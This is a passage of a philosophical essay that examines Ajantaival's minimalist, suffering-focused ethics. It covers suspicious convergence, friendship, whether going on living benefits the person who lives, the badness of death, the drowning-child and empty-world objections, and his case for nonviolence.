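Even if all these claims are true, it would be a surprising coincidence if the things people already enjoy were also what best reduces suffering. In 2016 Gregory Lewis called this kind of coincidence "suspicious convergence". Tall people tend to be heavy, but the tallest person in a town is seldom the heaviest. Similarly, music and friendship may well reduce suffering, but the amount of time someone likes to spend on them is unlikely to be the amount that reduces it most. People are also good at finding arguments for what they already wanted to do.

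Ajantaival's method is open to this suspicion because he starts with things people already value and looks for ways they reduce suffering. Someone who instead started with the worst suffering and looked for ways to reduce it might never think of novels.

Ajantaival agrees that it would be suspicious if everything people value for its own sake also served to minimise problems. He replies that different theories recommend similar things in everyday life but disagree about large-scale priorities. Anyone who wants to achieve as much as possible over a lifetime, whatever the goal, needs health, skills, good relationships and enough rest. But someone who thinks happiness is good in itself may want above all to ensure that humanity expands into space. A minimalist would prioritise avoiding the worst futures, since settling space could vastly increase suffering.

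The disagreement about space shows that minimalism is more than a new justification for what people already believe. The reply about everyday life is weaker, because it compares minimalists only with other people who devote their lives to a goal. A committed classical utilitarian would also give up many dinners and holidays. So minimalists can't assume that they may go on living as they like, and the limits Ajantaival himself sets suggest that they often may not. The woman who could manage 45 hours a week and works 35 because she likes her evenings free could be doing more. Ajantaival softens this by saying that his view makes no demands that hold whatever a person's health, wealth or surroundings.

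### Valuing friends

Suppose a woman asks an old friend why he has kept in touch for so many years, and he answers that their friendship has prevented more suffering than it has caused. She would probably be hurt, even if he were right.

Ajantaival thinks we usually do well not to trace where the value of things like friendship comes from. We can deny in theory that friendship has independent value and still correctly see that it is valuable. We also decide more efficiently if we simply treat our goals as valuable. He therefore recommends treating friendship, health and autonomy as if they were valuable in themselves until they conflict, and only then asking what their value depends on.

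This needn't involve self-deception, because on Ajantaival's view the friendship really is valuable, and the man usually has no need to think about why. A classical utilitarian who values friendship for the happiness it produces would have the same problem and give an equally cold answer. A minimalist also cares about the woman's suffering for her own sake, whatever the friendship does for anyone else.

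But conflicts are common. If the man has promised her his Saturday and a crisis helpline needs a volunteer, he has to choose, and Ajantaival would then have him consider the effects. He may decide that being a reliable friend prevents more suffering over the years than one shift would. If he decides the shift would prevent more, he should volunteer, and she may conclude that his friendship was always conditional.

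Friends also want more for each other than relief from suffering. When a friend who was already perfectly content falls in love, we are glad for her and think her life has become better. If she wasn't suffering at all before, a minimalist has to say that falling in love is no improvement in itself, and is good only if it prevents later suffering, hers or somebody else's. People who treat friendship as valuable without asking why may be better friends for it, but they will probably find this conclusion just as hard to believe.

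## Whether going on living can be good for the person who lives

If falling in love doesn't make an already content woman better off, then neither do forty more years of contentment. Her friends may need her throughout those years, so it may still be much better overall that she lives. But Ajantaival's argument from roles is only about a life's overall value, not about whether going on living is good for the person herself.

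Suppose the paramedic, now fifty, has 15 units of suffering ahead of her and will spare her patients another 400. Overall, it is better by 385 units that she lives on. But if we ask only what is good for her, a minimalist who counts only suffering has only the 15 units to count.

### What "better for oneself" means

In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) measures how well a life goes for someone by how free it is from whatever makes lives go badly. On this view, an operation that ends chronic pain makes the patient better off because it removes the pain, not because it adds anything good.

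An experience can then never be better than having no experience, so under tranquilism, being absorbed in work is no better than dreamless sleep. The meditator Roger Thisdell thinks every experience contains some unpleasantness, which disappears completely only when experience itself stops for a while in deep meditation. If he is right, even the best waking moment is slightly worse than unconsciousness.

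An experience can still help the person who has it by sparing her something worse later. The essay *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct* doubts that this covers everything people put up with for their own sake, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Magnus Vinding replies that exercise prevents the suffering of being unfit and feeling idle. The sprint likewise helps a woman if it causes her 1 unit of breathlessness but spares her 3 units of disappointment at missing the first act.

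But this only explains why she should look after her future self if she is going to have one. Exercise at forty is good for her because it prevents back pain at seventy. If she dies at sixty, there is no back pain to prevent. So the benefits of exercise can't make it good for her to reach seventy.

### How the badness of death depends on the theory

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we and our death never exist at the same time. The usual reply is that death is bad because it deprives us of the good things we would have had. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, accepts that this reply is strong if pleasures are good in themselves. If no experience is good in itself, death deprives nobody of anything good.

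Death may, however, spare people something bad. Let B be all the suffering in the rest of a woman's life. On an experientialist minimalist view that adds up suffering, living on has a value of −B for her, and a painless death has a value of 0. B can't be negative, so living on is never better for her, and it is worse if she will suffer at all. Epicurus claimed only that death is no loss, but this view implies that a painless death is better than living on for almost everyone, as far as their own experience goes.

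Other minimalists can avoid that result. Ajantaival notes that premature death can leave a person worse off if frustrated preferences count as bad even when the person never feels the frustration. Suppose a woman has 12 preferences of equal strength about her future, such as finishing a novel and seeing her children grow up. If she dies tonight, all 12 will go unfulfilled. If she lives, 3 of them will go unfulfilled, along with 5 of the new preferences she will form. She would then have 8 frustrated preferences instead of 12, so living is better for her.

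But this depends on how many preferences go unfulfilled. If 10 of her new ones did, living would leave her with 13 in all, and death would be better for her. The new preferences she fulfils count for nothing. Giving more weight to stronger preferences helps the case for living, since the wish to go on living is often very strong. A baby has no plans for death to frustrate, but Fehige counts the attitude people would have towards something if they fully represented it to themselves, which might extend to a baby's future. Johann Frick's similar theory is about interests, and a baby can plausibly have an interest in growing up without wishing to.

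According to objective list theories, some things affect how well a life goes regardless of what the person feels or wants. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding describes a version that lists only bads, such as ignorance, ill health and lack of autonomy. The list can also include premature death, as a bad separate from the projects it leaves unfinished. Vinding adds that death might be far more harmful under such a theory than under optimistic theories.

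Everybody dies, so the bad must be dying early. If each year short of 80 counts as 1 unit of bad, death at 30 is 50 units bad and death at 70 is 10, so the extra forty years make a difference of 40. A theory that counts each year up to 80 as 1 unit of good gives the same difference. A critic might therefore suspect that the minimalist has reintroduced independent goods under another name. But the two theories still disagree about creating people. If someone dies at 30 after an otherwise untroubled life, that life is worth −50 on the minimalist theory and +30 on the other.

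### The murdered child and the drowning child

In another essay, on peacefulness, Ajantaival assumes that only experiences matter and that the value of an experience doesn't depend on the rest of the life. One reader asked whether this means that a painless murder is always good for the victim, and that a painful one is too if it hurts less than the life ahead would have. The question was only about the victim's own interests, not whether murder is right. It seemed repugnant to the reader that the Nazis who shot young children probably did those children a favour. On this view, the children would no longer count as wronged, and the only victims would be people the murders harmed indirectly.

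Another reader used Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If drowning involves 30 units of suffering and the child would otherwise have an ordinary life containing 400, an experientialist minimalist who adds up suffering has to conclude that drowning is in the child's best interest. Yet a passer-by who stayed on the bank for that reason would seem deranged.

Giving unbearable suffering lexical priority might reverse that verdict. If drowning is unbearable and nothing later in the child's life would be, a minimalist who holds this view must favour the rescue for the child's own sake. But a painless murder involves no unbearable suffering, while a long life usually carries some risk of it.

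A defender of the essay objected to calling death "good". On an experientialist view, death has no value in itself and can at most be less bad than the alternative, as when someone puts down a moose hit by a car. This answers anyone who thinks minimalists celebrate death. But death could still do someone a favour, because a favour only has to leave them less badly off, as morphine does.

Minimalists can also say that the child has a right to live. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a view centred on reducing suffering can include duties and rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. The child would then count as a victim again, because we can wrong people without making them worse off. For example, a thief who steals a ticket for a plane that later crashes has wronged the ticket's owner, even though the theft saved her life.

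One critic doubts that a minimalist's other principles would stay the same. Someone who thinks life contains nothing good may decide that painlessly killing a sleeping person does no harm, and so isn't forbidden by "do no harm". Ajantaival answers that a duty not to kill needn't be based on effects on experience. This is a good answer for minimalists who accept such duties, but in his essay on peacefulness he assumes that only outcomes matter, and a right to life doesn't make living any better for the child.

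The defender of the essay also suggested judging each experience in the light of the whole life. Suppose a medical student has suffered 50 units in training, which count as 90 if she never gets to practise. If she has a full career, she will suffer another 30, for a total of 80. If she dies just before she qualifies, her total is 90, so death is worse for her by 10. This approach would do little to show that death is bad for a small child, who hasn't toiled towards anything yet. It is also odd for someone who thinks only experiences matter to say that the student's past misery gets worse because of something she will never experience.

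Offsetting views have similar implications. A classical utilitarian must also say that the child is better off drowning if the rest of the child's life would contain slightly more bad than good. Or suppose a man is suffering extremely. If we free him, he will live untroubled. If we leave him, the torment will go on for a long time and then be followed by an enormous amount of bliss. If the bliss is great enough, a classical utilitarian must say that leaving him is better, even though he would give anything for the pain to stop.

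Anyone who counts only pleasure and pain therefore faces the same kind of difficulty, and many people will find the tormented man's case worse than the drowning child's. But the classical utilitarian would leave the child in the pond only if a bad life lay ahead, while the experientialist minimalist has to say that death is better even for a child with a wonderful life ahead, if that life would contain more suffering than the drowning. Critics who think that knowledge, love or fulfilled wishes matter in themselves can reject both verdicts.

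Gloor admits that tranquilism has counterintuitive implications about killing happy people who want to go on living. He can add that their goals matter too. Ajantaival defends the experientialist view without that addition, and he questions whether extending one's life in an experience machine would be worthwhile solely for one's own sake. On the experientialist view, if we consider only the child, there is no reason to prefer a long happy life to a painless death.

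### Why minimalists should oppose killing

Ajantaival nevertheless thinks minimalists should rescue drowning children and firmly oppose killing, partly because people who die can no longer comfort or help others. But that reason doesn't apply to people whose lives are negative overall, and he wants to protect them too.

For them he relies on norms. If people can count on not being killed, they can trust one another and work together. Suppose the rest of a man's life would add 20 units of suffering to the world, even after counting all the good he does for others. Somebody who thinks of killing him painlessly and in secret may expect to prevent 20 units. But if there is one chance in 1,000 that the killing comes to light and damages trust at a cost of 100,000 units, the expected harm is 100 units, five times the supposed benefit. (The figures are invented.)

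Ajantaival calls the would-be killer's reasoning naive consequentialism. A naive consequentialist considers only direct and immediate effects, or accepts any means of reaching some ideal end state, whereas a sophisticated one considers effects over all time and takes seriously the risk of making things worse. Ajantaival expects violence in the name of preventing suffering to backfire by discrediting the cause, driving away potential allies and weakening respect for autonomy. If a small group tried to shut down every factory farm by force, for example, it would probably fail and turn more powerful groups against the animals' cause.

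Because such effects are hard to calculate, a sophisticated consequentialist mostly follows rules. Ajantaival recommends "pragmatically absolute nonviolence", which he thinks people should make part of their character. People easily convince themselves that their own case is an exception, but it rarely is. People who judge their own lives during a period of despair are especially likely to be wrong, because despair makes them overestimate the suffering ahead and underestimate how much they matter to others.

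These are strong reasons, and a classical utilitarian gives much the same ones for not secretly killing an unhappy hermit. But these reasons depend on how the killing affects other people. If nobody will ever find out and no norm will be weakened, the sophisticated minimalist can still say that a good person wouldn't kill the hermit, but can't say that the death is a loss to the hermit. The reader who asked about the murdered children wanted a reason that concerned the children themselves.

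### The empty world

The same reasoning applies to everyone at once. On Ajantaival's theory, an empty world is no worse than any other, and better than any world that will contain suffering. If a button could instantly and painlessly end such a world, pressing it would bring about the better outcome. This holds even if billions of people live in bliss and one of them will have a single, mildly unpleasant moment.

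R. N. Smart raised an objection of this kind against negative utilitarianism in 1958. Knutsson lists J. J. C. Smart, Toby Ord and Torbjörn Tännsjö among the later writers who have used it, and notes that such critics usually sympathise with traditional utilitarianism.

Ajantaival suspects that part of our horror comes from a bias towards leaving things as they are, so he reverses the question and asks whether we would create the near-perfect paradise from nothing, knowing that someone in it would suffer. Many people would readily say yes, so the reversal won't persuade them. Reversing the question also equates ending a world with never starting it. That is correct if only future experiences count, but anyone who thinks that existing people have a claim to continue their lives will reject the comparison.

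He also argues that offsetting views have worse implications. Classical utilitarians would prefer a paradise that ends in hell for everyone to a world whose inhabitants will be peaceful and content for ever but never feel any positive pleasure, as long as the paradise contains enough intense bliss to outweigh the hell. And if the goods and bads in a world's future exactly balance, they must prefer ending that world to adding a single pinprick. The first implication is a serious problem for classical utilitarians. The second is less of a problem, because the balanced world contains as much bad as good, and its end may not seem as terrible as the end of a near-perfect paradise.

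Ajantaival argues that in practice minimalists should not try to bring about an empty world, partly because the outcome is uncertain. If humans alone died out, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth disappeared, it could evolve again. Another civilisation might also settle the parts of space that humans would have reached, and cause more suffering there than humans would have. People able and willing to end all suffering on Earth might do more good by surviving to prevent it elsewhere.

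Cooperation is another reason not to try to empty the world. Almost everyone would regard the attempt as an attack on everything they care about, and the conflict could make the future more ruthless. People with very different values can agree on preventing the worst futures, which Ajantaival thinks matters far more. Suppose an empty future has a value of 0, a decent one −10 and a terrible one −10,000. Replacing a decent future with an empty one would prevent 10 units of suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a terrible future to a decent one would prevent about 100 units in expectation. A failed attempt to empty the world would do as much harm if it made a terrible future one percentage point more likely.

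Ending all suffering on Earth may still appeal to people because it would solve the problem there completely. Daniel Bartels reported in 2006 that people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, although most of them agreed on reflection that the larger number should count. Ajantaival thinks a similar preference could lead minimalists to concentrate on Earth and neglect the risk of much greater suffering beyond it.

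These practical reasons don't apply to the button, which is assumed to work perfectly and provoke no conflict. In that case, Ajantaival accepts what his theory implies, though he admits that ending the near-perfect paradise worries him too.
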